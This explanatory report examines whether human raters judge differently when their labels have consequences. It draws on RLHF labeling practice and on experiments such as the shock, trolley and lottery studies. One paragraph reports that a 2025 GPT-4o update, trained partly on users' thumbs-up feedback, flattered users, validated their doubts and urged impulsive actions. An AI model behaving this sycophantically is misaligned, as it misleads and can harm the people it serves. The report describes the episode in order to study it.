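# Do people judge differently when their feedback has consequences? Evidence and implications for AI training data

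## How human judgments become training data, and what counts as a consequence

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers first train them on very large collections of text, which makes them fluent and gives them a good deal of knowledge but leaves them prone to unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers. To correct this, developers gather human judgments of the models' answers and train the models towards answers that people would judge favorably. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each recorded judgment is called a label, and whoever supplies it is a rater. Raters may be paid annotators, experts or ordinary users, and some developers now use another AI model as a rater.

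Most labels have no consequences for the rater. A rater generally earns the same for picking the worse of two answers as for picking the better one, and seldom learns what the finished model tells people. Outside AI, economists and psychologists have spent decades testing whether people answer differently when something depends on the answer. If they do, a model trained on labels without consequences may have learned from judgments that its raters would not have made if something had depended on them.

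### How developers collect labels

The most common label is a choice between two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that properties such as tone, safety and creativity are hard to pin down in a single correct answer, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest of two responses. When the workers were deliberately provoking the model into bad behavior (red-teaming), they chose the more harmful response instead.

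Much of the field still follows the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in detail. About 40 contractors read prompts and several answers to each. They scored every answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes or no to whether it had each of a list of faults, such as "Gives harmful advice". Then they ranked the answers, four to nine at a time. Ranking produced labels quickly, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices.

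Later projects are larger and more elaborate. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for the chip company NVIDIA with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", and they could also mark neither answer as valid. The team kept the three judgments closest together and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each answer separately for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare answers side by side.

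Users also supply labels by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports. The company still uses paid raters too. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), excerpted by ConductAtlas, it lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work it obtains through data-work platforms.

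These labels are noisy even when nothing about the situation changes, so researchers studying stakes have to distinguish their effect from this noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters who judged 75 comparisons a second time preferred the same answer in 68 percent of them. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. Ouyang and colleagues report that the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

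### How the labels train a model

Tens of thousands of labeled prompts cannot cover everything users will ask, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how raters would judge an answer. They usually start from a copy of a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. For each labeled pair, training adjusts the reward model so that the answer the rater chose scores higher than the other, and the gap between the two scores determines the predicted probability of that choice. Liu and colleagues point out that such data fix only the differences between scores, so a score has no meaning on its own.

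Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. To check whether it had merely learned the quirks of particular labelers, they split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the labels from four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted about 72 percent of the choices made by labelers in the four training groups and about 70 percent of those made by the group left out.

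The language model then writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater needs to read these answers. The reward model only approximates what raters think, so unrestrained training can push the language model towards answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labeled pairs, so human choices still supply the target.

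### What can depend on a judgment

Stakes are what the rater or someone else can gain or lose from a judgment. There are four kinds, and people may treat them differently.

Pay can depend on the answer. An experimenter may offer a bonus for each correct judgment, or carry out one of the participant's choices with real money. Commercial labelers are seldom paid according to their individual answers, but their labels can affect whether they get the job. Ouyang and colleagues chose their labelers partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' verdicts, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. This rewards labelers for matching the researchers, even when the researchers are wrong.

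A judgment can also help or hurt the person it is about, as a teacher's grade or a manager's appraisal does. Labelers mostly judge machine-written text, so their ratings usually don't affect the person being judged, because there isn't one. The InstructGPT researchers, however, scored sample answers written by job candidates and used each candidate's average score to help decide whom to hire.

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone. Wang and colleagues required a justification of 10 to 50 words with every preference. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle personal information, scrutinized its annotators more closely. They had to write reasons of a minimum length, the interface warned them about contradictions, and a language model audited every explanation and flagged the poor ones.

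Lastly, a label may change a system that other people use, even when users are rating only their own conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in its training. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought it had likely amplified the shift.

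An effect like this exists whether or not the rater is aware of it, but it can influence the judgment only if the rater believes it exists. Even a rater who tries to picture the effect may find it hard. Ouyang and colleagues at first had labelers mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the answers.

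Two laboratory games recur in research on money and on other people's welfare. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and divides it with an anonymous second player, who has no say. The first player could keep everything, but most give something away. They typically give around 20 percent according to *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* (Novakova and Flegr, 2013), and nearer 30 percent according to *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*.

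In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the first player's offer, which leaves both with nothing. Mean offers are usually between 40 and 50 percent of the total, and Novakova and Flegr note that second players refuse offers of 20 percent or less more than half the time. A generous offer may therefore just be an attempt to avoid refusal, and researchers devised the dictator game to remove that strategic motive.

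Experimenters can run either game with real money or ask people to imagine the money, and can then compare the two.

### What can change in the judgment

Suppose an annotator compares two replies to a user who asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. Reply A is short and friendly and says that taking it for a few days will do no harm. Reply B says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some of these tablets, strain the kidneys, and it advises the user to check with a pharmacist. Suppose also that the annotator's label has some consequence.

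She may take more care. Working fast, she might choose A because it reads well, or choose more or less at random. With more effort, she looks up the combination, finds that A leaves out a real risk, and chooses B. She is applying the same standards to better information. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a likely sign of carelessness in PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of AI answers. One annotator scored a useless reply, which only repeated the user's prompt, at 47 on one occasion and at 1 on another. But inconsistent ratings can have other causes. A PRISM annotator scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and Ghafouri and colleagues think that such content gives people no real basis for a preference. If so, more effort would do little to make these ratings more consistent.

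Stakes may instead move the bar, the point at which the annotator calls an answer harmful, or calls it much better rather than slightly better. An annotator who has read both replies closely and knows what A omits might still mark "Gives harmful advice" either way. She might choose no because most people who take ibuprofen for a few days come to no harm, or yes because some will, and she would understand the reply equally well in both cases. Leniency is a shift towards the more favorable verdict on the same reply. Wang and colleagues found that annotators from one vendor leaned towards strong verdicts and those from another towards hedged ones, which may reflect a difference in the bar. They suspect that the vendors had trained people differently, although the prompts also differed.

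How carefully people rate and how strict they are can be hard to tell apart in the data. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than more consistent ones. The less consistent annotators may have been more permissive. But random mistakes would also lower the average for plainly harmful prompts, because someone who means to give a rating near 100 can miss by much more below it than above it.

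Or the annotator may begin to answer a different question. "Which reply is better?" could mean which one she would like to receive, which one the company wants, which one is medically accurate, or which one a system with millions of users ought to give. She might pick A for herself, because she is healthy and in a hurry, but B for the public. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) traces this ambiguity to the role developers intend raters to play. Raters may stand in for the designers, supply evidence about facts or community opinion, or decide with some authority how a system should behave. Developers who want raters to stand in for the designers could ask "Which best fits company policy?", while those who want raters to decide could ask "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?"

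Developers have not settled on one role for annotators. Coyne shows from developers' own descriptions that the InstructGPT researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, while those at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Where instructions leave the role open, Coyne expects annotators to answer different questions and produce a hodgepodge of labels. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that even "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Showing a rater the same item again will not expose the difference, because she can apply her own reading consistently.

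Instructions can change the question raters answer without changing what they stand to gain or lose. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data. For the final evaluations, the instructions ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. Labelers could still prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in a "high stakes domain" such as medical advice. A labeler who followed both sets of instructions could have preferred the friendly reply about ibuprofen during training and the cautious one during evaluation, even if they took the same care and had the same opinion of the risk both times.

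### Four views of what stakes do

Researchers disagree about which of these changes to expect. Some think that judgments without stakes do not show what people would do once their choice takes effect. Others think that stakes mostly make people try harder and leave their judgments largely unchanged. Some expect raters to become lenient when an unfavorable rating can hurt someone. Others think that people who know they are training a system try to teach it by giving the answers they want it to learn from.

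## The view that judgments without stakes do not show what people would do

Some psychologists think that what people say they would do is a poor guide to their behavior. Most people will say, for example, that they would give up £20 to spare a stranger pain. But someone who only imagines that choice has no money at stake and sees nobody suffering, so she may answer from the moral rules she believes in. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice takes effect. They have long studied it in surveys about what people would pay for things, and moral psychologists have looked for the same difference in choices about who gets hurt.

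An annotator who asks which reply she would want if she were the user is also imagining a choice. If these psychologists are right, her label may record a preference she would not act on.

### Paying to spare a stranger pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) argued that everyday moral choices mostly involve weighing harm to someone else against a gain for oneself, which the dilemmas in psychology experiments seldom did. They built a task around that conflict. Each participant received £20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to another person. Spending the full pound canceled the shock, and spending nothing left it at its strongest. At the end, the participant pressed a button that multiplied her remaining money by a random number from 1 to 10, so she could go home with as much as £200.

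To make this convincing, the team had the participant meet the other person, feel a mild sample shock on her own wrist, and watch a video of the other person's hand reacting after each decision. The other person was in fact working with the researchers, and the videos showed real shocks that the team had filmed earlier.

Twenty people made these choices for real, and 26 others read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. Those choosing for real kept an average of £12.52 of their £20, while the readers said they would keep an average of £1.53. Everyone in the real task kept some money, but only 7 percent of the readers said they would keep any. FeldmanHall and colleagues had also described the task to a separate sample of 88 people, and 74 percent expected the opposite, that people would inflict less harm when the choice was real.

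The people in the real task were not indifferent to the shocks. Keeping £12.52 meant spending about 37 pence a round, which softened the shocks without stopping them. The readers couldn't choose a partial amount, because the only question at the end of their description was whether they would spend the £20 to make sure no shocks reached the other person or keep the money. The average and spread that FeldmanHall and colleagues reported are almost exactly what would result if two of the 26 readers had kept all £20 and the rest had given up everything. A reader who would really have paid half had to choose all or nothing, and most people in that position would probably choose the more respectable answer, which was to give up the money. So some of the £11 gap may come from the form of the question.

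Both groups were small, and they arrived with different expectations. FeldmanHall and colleagues told people in the real task that they were joining a study of economic decisions, to avoid priming them to think about morality. The readers instead imagined volunteering for a psychology experiment about shocks. The researchers took this problem seriously but thought it could not explain such a large gap. They also considered whether people kept the money because they suspected a trick. They had excluded four participants who voiced serious doubts, and the 15 who believed in the shocks most firmly still kept £11.75.

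The second study by FeldmanHall and colleagues casts doubt on whether the stakes themselves made the difference. They wrote three more imagined versions, each closer to the real task. In one, 63 people read a longer description. In another, 18 people worked through all 20 rounds on a computer while imagining the money and the victim. In the most realistic version, 15 people did what the real participants had done, including meeting the other person and feeling the sample shock, but they received no money, they knew that nobody would be shocked, and a blank blue screen replaced the video. The amount people kept rose with each step towards the real task, and in the most realistic version it was almost the same as in the real one.

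FeldmanHall and colleagues take this to mean that people given a bare description fall back on the rule against harming others, because imaginary money has little influence on them. On this view, a fuller experience makes them consider the money again. That may be so, but the 15 people in the most realistic version had nothing at stake. They had met the other person, felt the shock and made 20 separate decisions, and this was enough to make their answers similar to those of people playing for up to £200. With groups of 15 and 20, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it raises the possibility that a rater who knew much more about the user and the situation would judge much as she would if her answer had consequences.

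### One against five

Most imagined choices in moral psychology derive from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Philosophers call diverting it a consequentialist choice because it leads to the least harm. People who refuse often hold the deontological position that it is wrong to harm someone deliberately, even to save others. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) worried in *Revisiting External Validity* that such dilemmas are too unrealistic for researchers to learn much about moral life from them. Nobody gains anything by diverting the trolley, so an experimenter who makes the problem real is testing something other than selfishness.

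Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a version of the trolley problem with live mice. Each student at Ghent University saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16 percent did not press the button, while 34 percent of the 83 students who only read about the situation said they would not press it.

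When the timer ran out, no mouse received a shock. Afterwards, the students said they had been, on average, 55 percent certain that no shock would come. Only 12 had been completely certain, and the results were much the same without them. Most students also reported feeling very uncomfortable, which is hard to explain if they thought the shock was fake. But a choice that will probably hurt nobody is milder than the one the other group read about. The students facing the cages also had a running clock and an experimenter in the background, so the two groups differed in more than the prospect of a real shock.

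Bostyn and colleagues could only speculate about the cause of the shift. People have no experience of such situations and may misjudge what they would do. They may also want to look good, and refusing to hurt an innocent mouse looks good when no other mice will suffer for it. Bostyn and colleagues note that other researchers had seen people choose by outcome more often in virtual reality than on paper. Nobody gets hurt in virtual reality, so vividness could explain part of the shift in their study too.

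### Whether imagined answers predict real ones

If consequences changed everyone's judgments in the same way, raters who were stricter than others in hypothetical cases would still be stricter in real ones, and a developer could adjust for the change in the average. The problem would be more serious if hypothetical answers did not help predict which people would do what.

One or two weeks before the laboratory session, Bostyn and colleagues also had the students rate how acceptable it would be to sacrifice someone in each of ten imagined dilemmas. Among students who then only read about the mice, those who had found sacrifice more acceptable were more willing to press the button. The odds ratio was 2.14, meaning that the odds of pressing roughly doubled with a higher score (a ratio of 1 would mean no connection). Among students who faced real cages, the ratio was 1.35, too close to 1 to rule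 out chance. However, the students in this group who had found sacrifice more acceptable doubted themselves less and felt less uncomfortable about the decision, and those of them who pressed the button did so sooner.

Four groups of researchers published commentaries in 2019. One group, Evans and Brandt (2019), objected that a clear connection in one group of students and an unclear one in another do not show that the two connections differ. When they tested for a difference directly, they did not find a significant one. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point. With only 83 students in the imagined group, they wrote, their study had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference of this kind. They maintained that the result for the real choices was informative on its own, because 192 students gave them a 97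 percent chance of detecting a connection as strong as the one in the imagined group. Each side also calculated how far the data should shift a reader's opinion. Evans and Brandt's figure leaned towards no difference, and Bostyn and Roets's leaned slightly towards a difference, but Bostyn and Roets thought neither figure was strong enough to decide the matter.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) doubted that the ten dilemmas were the right instrument. The students had rated both options in each dilemma, sacrificing someone and refusing to. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other and found that the difference was weakly related to what students did with the real mice. Bostyn and Roets replied that the subtraction loses information, since a student who approves strongly of both options gets the same score as one who disapproves of both. Plunkett and Greene's larger objection was that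 psychologists use trolley dilemmas to separate the mental processes within a person, much as vision researchers use flashing checkerboards, and never meant them as "surrogates for real-world emergencies". If so, failing to predict behavior is not a flaw in the dilemmas, though it still matters to anyone who wants to use such answers as a guide to behavior.

Later studies found more of a connection. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues replaced the mice with people and gave real shocks. Across two studies, 794 participants answered imagined dilemmas and later came to a laboratory where three volunteers working with the researchers sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the volunteers would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to send it to the third instead. To do this, a participant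 could walk up to that person, look them in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder, as Bostyn describes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Neither standing close to the victim nor the volunteers' gender significantly affected what people chose.

This time the imagined answers did predict the real choices. The paper's summary describes the prediction as moderate, while Bostyn, writing for general readers, calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, the mouse study no longer supports the strong conclusion that imagined answers have nothing to do with real behavior.

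The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that a person's first decision did not help to predict the second. Some participants explained that the single volunteer was worse off for suffering alone, and others preferred to leave the matter to fate to avoid responsibility for choosing the victim. A dilemma on paper, where the victims have no history, shows almost none of this. The switching also complicates the idea that a real choice reveals a person's settled preference, because both choices were equally real and people still changed their decision once someone had already suffered.

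*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) tested prediction over a much longer interval. It recruited 301 people who had answered imagined trolley problems online four or five years earlier and showed them trolleys heading for bags of money, each of which stood for another participant's $1 bonus. Some decisions were selected at random and carried out. Participants kept their own bonuses whatever they decided. People who had always minimized deaths in the imagined problems were about 13 percentage points more likely than others to minimize lost bonuses every time. The study found no reliable sign that people who had needlessly diverted the imagined trolley, killing at least as many as they saved, did the same with the bonuses. A dollar is a small stake, and losing a bonus is very unlike dying, so a connection that lasts for years and across such different harms is some evidence that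 imagined answers reflect something stable.

Yet the traits that predict people's choices in imagined problems do not always predict the same choices in real ones. In Dickinson's data, people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether they think past a tempting wrong answer, were less likely to be consistent minimizers in the imagined problems but more likely to be so when bonuses were at stake. Callous personality traits predicted harmful choices in the imagined problems but not when the money was real. Similarly, in the mouse study by Bostyn and colleagues, students with more psychopathic traits approved more of sacrifice on paper but were no more or less likely to press the real button. Psychologists had taken the link on paper as a sign that people who would sacrifice one to save many simply care less about the one. If the link disappears once the choice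 is real, it may reflect how people answer questionnaires more than how much they care.

Weak prediction is also partly to be expected when studies collect so little data. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, calls the evidence that dilemma answers predict moral behavior "rather mixed" and notes that many studies measured the answer once and the behavior once. A single measurement depends a good deal on chance. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often failed to repeat their own choices, with nothing at stake either time. If one of those rounds had carried stakes, a researcher could easily have mistaken ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the stakes.

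### Which way the answers move

A developer who corrected for the absence of stakes by always discounting raters' concern for others would get some cases wrong. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that real money made people readier to let a stranger suffer, which suggests that people overstate their concern for others when nothing depends on their answers. But the students facing real mice moved towards the choice that causes less suffering overall, so the same discount would be wrong for cases like theirs.

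In both experiments, people in the imagined version kept more closely to a rule against harming others, while people in the real version gave more weight to something else. This was their own gain in one experiment and the number of victims in the other. That pattern describes the two experiments reasonably well, but a developer can't use it to predict what the "something else" will be in a new case. In the study with human volunteers, it was often fairness between people who had already been shocked and people who had not.

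Psychologists also have no theory that reliably predicts the direction of the effect. FeldmanHall and colleagues think real choices arouse feelings that imagined ones do not, and that this is why the money influences people. A leading theory of trolley problems also emphasizes feelings, but holds that they make people refuse to sacrifice anyone. Bostyn and colleagues observe that this theory predicts more refusals when the mice are real, but they found fewer than half as many as when the mice were hypothetical. Until researchers can predict which feelings a situation will arouse and how those feelings will affect choices, they can learn how stakes change a particular kind of judgment only by testing that kind.

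### Doing something and judging it

The people in the experiments so far either acted or said how they would act. Annotators usually make judgments instead, such as which of two answers is better or whether an answer is harmful, and a person can judge an act wrong and still commit it. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, criticized the mouse study for this reason, because Bostyn and colleagues never asked the students whether pressing the button was morally appropriate. The students facing real cages may have made the same moral judgment as the readers and only acted differently.

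The same three researchers, Gold, Pulford and Colman, had recorded both judgments and acts a few years earlier in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014). They first gave 1,215 people one of several imagined scenarios. Some read about the runaway trolley, where a man called Peter was either a bystander or a passenger. Others read about a game show in which five contestants are about to lose their winnings, and Peter can prevent this by pressing a button that makes another contestant lose theirs instead. Here he was either a member of the audience or a contestant. Respondents to the trolley scenarios more often thought that Peter should act when he was a passenger, but in the game show they more often thought so when he was a member of the audience.

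Gold and colleagues then held the game show for real. Groups of 35 to 40 people sat at computers, some as players in a quiz and some as the audience. Once six players had won £10 each, the experimenters announced that five of them were about to lose the money. Some participants, the actors, could press a button to make the sixth winner lose the £10 instead. The experimenters later carried out one actor's decision. Other participants, the observers, said whether the actor should press the button.

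Over three-quarters of the actors pressed the button, yet on a scale from 1 (wrong) to 9 (right) they rated pressing it 4.22 on average, slightly on the "wrong" side. The observers' average was 4.45, a difference well within chance. Being able to press the button had no detectable effect on people's moral judgments, and those judgments were a poor guide to what the actors did.

Opinions about what the actor *should* do were less consistent. Of the observers who took a side, 67 percent said that a player should press the button and 47 percent said that a member of the audience should. This reverses the pattern in the imagined game show, and Gold and colleagues take it as a sign that people judge real events differently from imagined ones. But the evidence is weak. In the imagined show with £10 prizes, the difference between the two roles fell just short of statistical significance. The opposite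 difference in the real quiz was also not significant when Gold and colleagues used the full nine-point ratings, and only just reached significance when they sorted the ratings into yes and no. Bostyn and Roets add that the people who lost out in such experiments lost only a benefit that the experimenters had given them, which may not feel like harm.

The observers' position was close to an annotator's. They were judging something that would really happen to people in the same room, but only an actor's decision could change who got paid. The quiz therefore shows how people judge real events, but not whether they would judge differently if their own ratings decided the result. Observers in the audience favored pressing the button more than observers who were playing, perhaps because players could more easily imagine being the one who lost. Gold and colleagues considered two explanations for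 the gap between actors and observers. Actors may have pressed the button against their better judgment, or having the power to decide may have changed their view of what they ought to do. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right because they had not asked the actors what they ought to do, for fear of hearing excuses.

In another commentary on the mouse study, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended imagined dilemmas. They argued that few people ever have to choose who gets hurt, but nearly everyone judges those who do, and imagined cases show how people make these judgments. Bostyn and Roets agreed that this is worth knowing even where it does not predict behavior. The defense suits annotators well, because a developer who wants to learn what people consider harmful is asking for judgments of this kind. These judgments are not wrong just because the same people might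 behave worse under temptation. Gold and colleagues also remark that a difference between real and imagined responses cannot show which of them is correct.

Some labels, however, do depend on predicting one's own behavior. An annotator who chooses the reply she "would rather receive" is guessing what she would want in the user's place. At her desk, she may feel sure that she would want the cautious reply about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets and would go and ask the pharmacist. With a bad headache late at night, she might trust the friendly reply. FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt labels like this one, because the people who read about the shocks made the same kind of guess about themselves. It gives less reason to doubt a label that records whether the friendly reply leaves out a risk. Participants in the real task gained money by letting the shocks go ahead,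 whereas the annotator gains none by calling a risky reply safe, though she can save time by not looking up the drugs.

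## The view that stakes change effort more than judgment

Many experimental economists think that people with nothing at stake are careless more often than insincere, and that this is the main problem with answers that have no consequences. On this view, people skim, guess and get bored, and money makes them concentrate. An annotator who looks up the drugs before comparing the two replies about ibuprofen, for example, may spend ten minutes on a label, but she would earn the same for one she rushed in thirty seconds. If this view is right, rewarding her for good labels would correct some mistakes and make her more consistent, but her typical answer would stay about the same. A developer could then get much the same benefit by collecting more labels and letting the random mistakes cancel out.

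Economists call an answer "paid" when the person's pay depends on what they answer. Most annotators receive a flat fee, so their answers are unpaid in this sense.

### What money does to effort

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people could earn through their answers. Most often, average performance did not change, though the answers often became less scattered. They used the studies they happened to know, plus every such article in four leading economics journals from 1990 to 1998, and told readers to treat the result as an informed essay. They also counted results instead of pooling the data, so they could have missed small effects.

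Their explanation borrows from the economics of production, treating effort as labor and what a person already knows as capital. Money increases effort, but extra effort helps only people who have the knowledge the task requires. For example, Libby and Lipe had people study a list of 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a firm. Those who could earn about ten cents per item, with a bonus for the top scorers, worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee and recalled 12.0 items instead of 9.8. When they only had to recognize the items on a new list, the incentive group scored 16.3 and the flat-fee group 15.8. Searching memory for longer brings back more items, but it does little to make an item on a list look more familiar.

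Extra effort can also fail to improve accuracy, or even reduce it. Arkes and colleagues asked people to predict which students had won honors and gave them a simple formula that was right 70 percent of the time. People paid for each correct prediction tended to abandon the formula for their own judgment, and did slightly worse than people who weren't paid.

Stakes have a more regular effect on how widely answers vary. When Irwin and colleagues raised the penalty for misstating what one would pay for an item, the average bid hardly moved, but the standard deviation of the bids fell by half. Camerer and Hogarth think money mostly removes extreme answers from people who were not really trying. An annotator who clicks through comparisons without reading them would be one such person.

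Critics of laboratory research often argue that people would reason properly if enough money depended on it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer more than a typical participant's monthly income. Each student answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions of a different type with a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer.

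The students answered only questions that people commonly get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and the student has to say what the ball costs. The intuitive answer is 10, but the correct answer is 5. In another, 1 percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test detects 80 percent of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. The student has to say how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. The chance is therefore about 8 in 103, or just under 8 percent, but most people guess much higher.

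Students who could win $130 took 39 percent longer to answer than students who could win $1.30. On questions like the bat-and-ball problem, the share of correct answers rose from 38 percent to about 48 percent. Enke and colleagues found no reliable improvement on the other tasks, and error rates at the highest stakes still ranged from 40 to 90 percent. They had asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to forecast the results. The forecasters expected the $1.30 bonus to improve performance by about a quarter, and the $130 bonus to improve it by another quarter.

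Enke and colleagues suspect that most of the tasks require a way of looking at the problem that people don't gain through effort alone. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can add up the prices and see that they come to 120, which is too much. But someone who hasn't thought to count the healthy women may not do so just because she spends longer on the question. Among students with the same bonus, an extra minute was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of answering correctly.

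The evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. For the most abstract questions, Enke and colleagues could rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points from the larger bonus. For versions of the same problems in more familiar terms, they could not rule out gains as large as 14 to 18 points. Participants also always answered the unpaid questions first, so the comparison between no bonus and a small one is less reliable than the comparison between the two bonuses.

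Some labeling errors probably come from too little effort and others from too little knowledge. The friendly reply about ibuprofen is a little like the bat-and-ball problem, because it sounds right but a quick check would expose what it leaves out. A subtle flaw in a legal argument or a statistical analysis is more like the screening question, because an annotator without the training may not know there is anything to check. A bonus might help with the ibuprofen reply, but to catch the subtle flaw the developer needs an annotator with the relevant training.

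### Preferences that money leaves alone

Enke and colleagues deliberately chose questions with a correct answer. Many labeling questions have no correct answer, so it matters whether money also leaves people's preferences unchanged.

The view seems to hold for preferences about when to receive money. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, asked people to choose between a sum soon and a larger sum later, such as €10 today or €12 in a month. In Seville, 120 students made 20 of these choices. A third of them knew they would receive the money from one of their choices, a third had a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, and a third knew that nobody would get anything. The team repeated the experiment with 721 households in northern Nigeria.

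In the ten decisions with the shorter delay, the Seville students chose to wait for the larger sum 5.6 times on average, whether the money was real or imagined. In Nigeria the two groups differed by less than half a choice in ten, which is well within chance. Real money did not reliably make answers less varied either. The paid group in Nigeria gave less varied answers than the unpaid group when the delay was long but not when it was short, and in Seville the paid answers were, if anything, slightly more varied.

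Neither experiment was well suited to detecting a difference. The Seville study had about 40 students in each group, so it could have missed a gap of one choice in ten. The Nigerian study was much larger, but 65 percent of participants took the earlier money in every short-delay decision and 80 percent did so in every long-delay one, which left little room for choices to differ. Brañas-Garza and colleagues still consider the question largely settled, because most earlier, smaller studies had also found no difference, but they warn that the result does not carry over to choices about risk or about other people's welfare.

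### When the typical answer moves

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, showed why the warning about risk is needed. They gave people ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or 10 cents. In both lotteries, the chance of winning the higher prize was 10% in the first choice and rose by 10 percentage points each time, reaching 100% in the last. A person who cared only about average winnings would pick the safer lottery four times and then switch to the riskier one. Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 or 90, and had people choose both with imaginary money and with cash.

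| Size of the prizes | Average safe choices, imaginary money | Average safe choices, real money |
|---|---|---|
| Original | not tested | 5.2 |
| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious as the prizes grew, but their caution hardly changed when the prizes were imaginary. Only 19 people faced prizes 50 times the original size, and only 18 faced prizes 90 times the original size, but the pattern also held for individuals in the larger group. Of the 93 people who chose with both real and imaginary money at 20 times the original prizes, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less cautious.

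More careful thought does not explain this well. After the round with large cash prizes, the same people chose among the small prizes again, almost exactly as they had at the start. If the large prizes had merely made them work out what they wanted, some of the change in their choices should have carried over.

Harrison and colleagues objected that people had always faced the large cash prizes after at least one earlier round, so the order of the rounds could have contributed to the result. Holt and Laury answered with a second paper, also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, in which each person saw only one version. Multiplying the prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 when the prizes were real, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when they were imaginary. The imagined answers were therefore about right for small prizes and wrong only for large ones.

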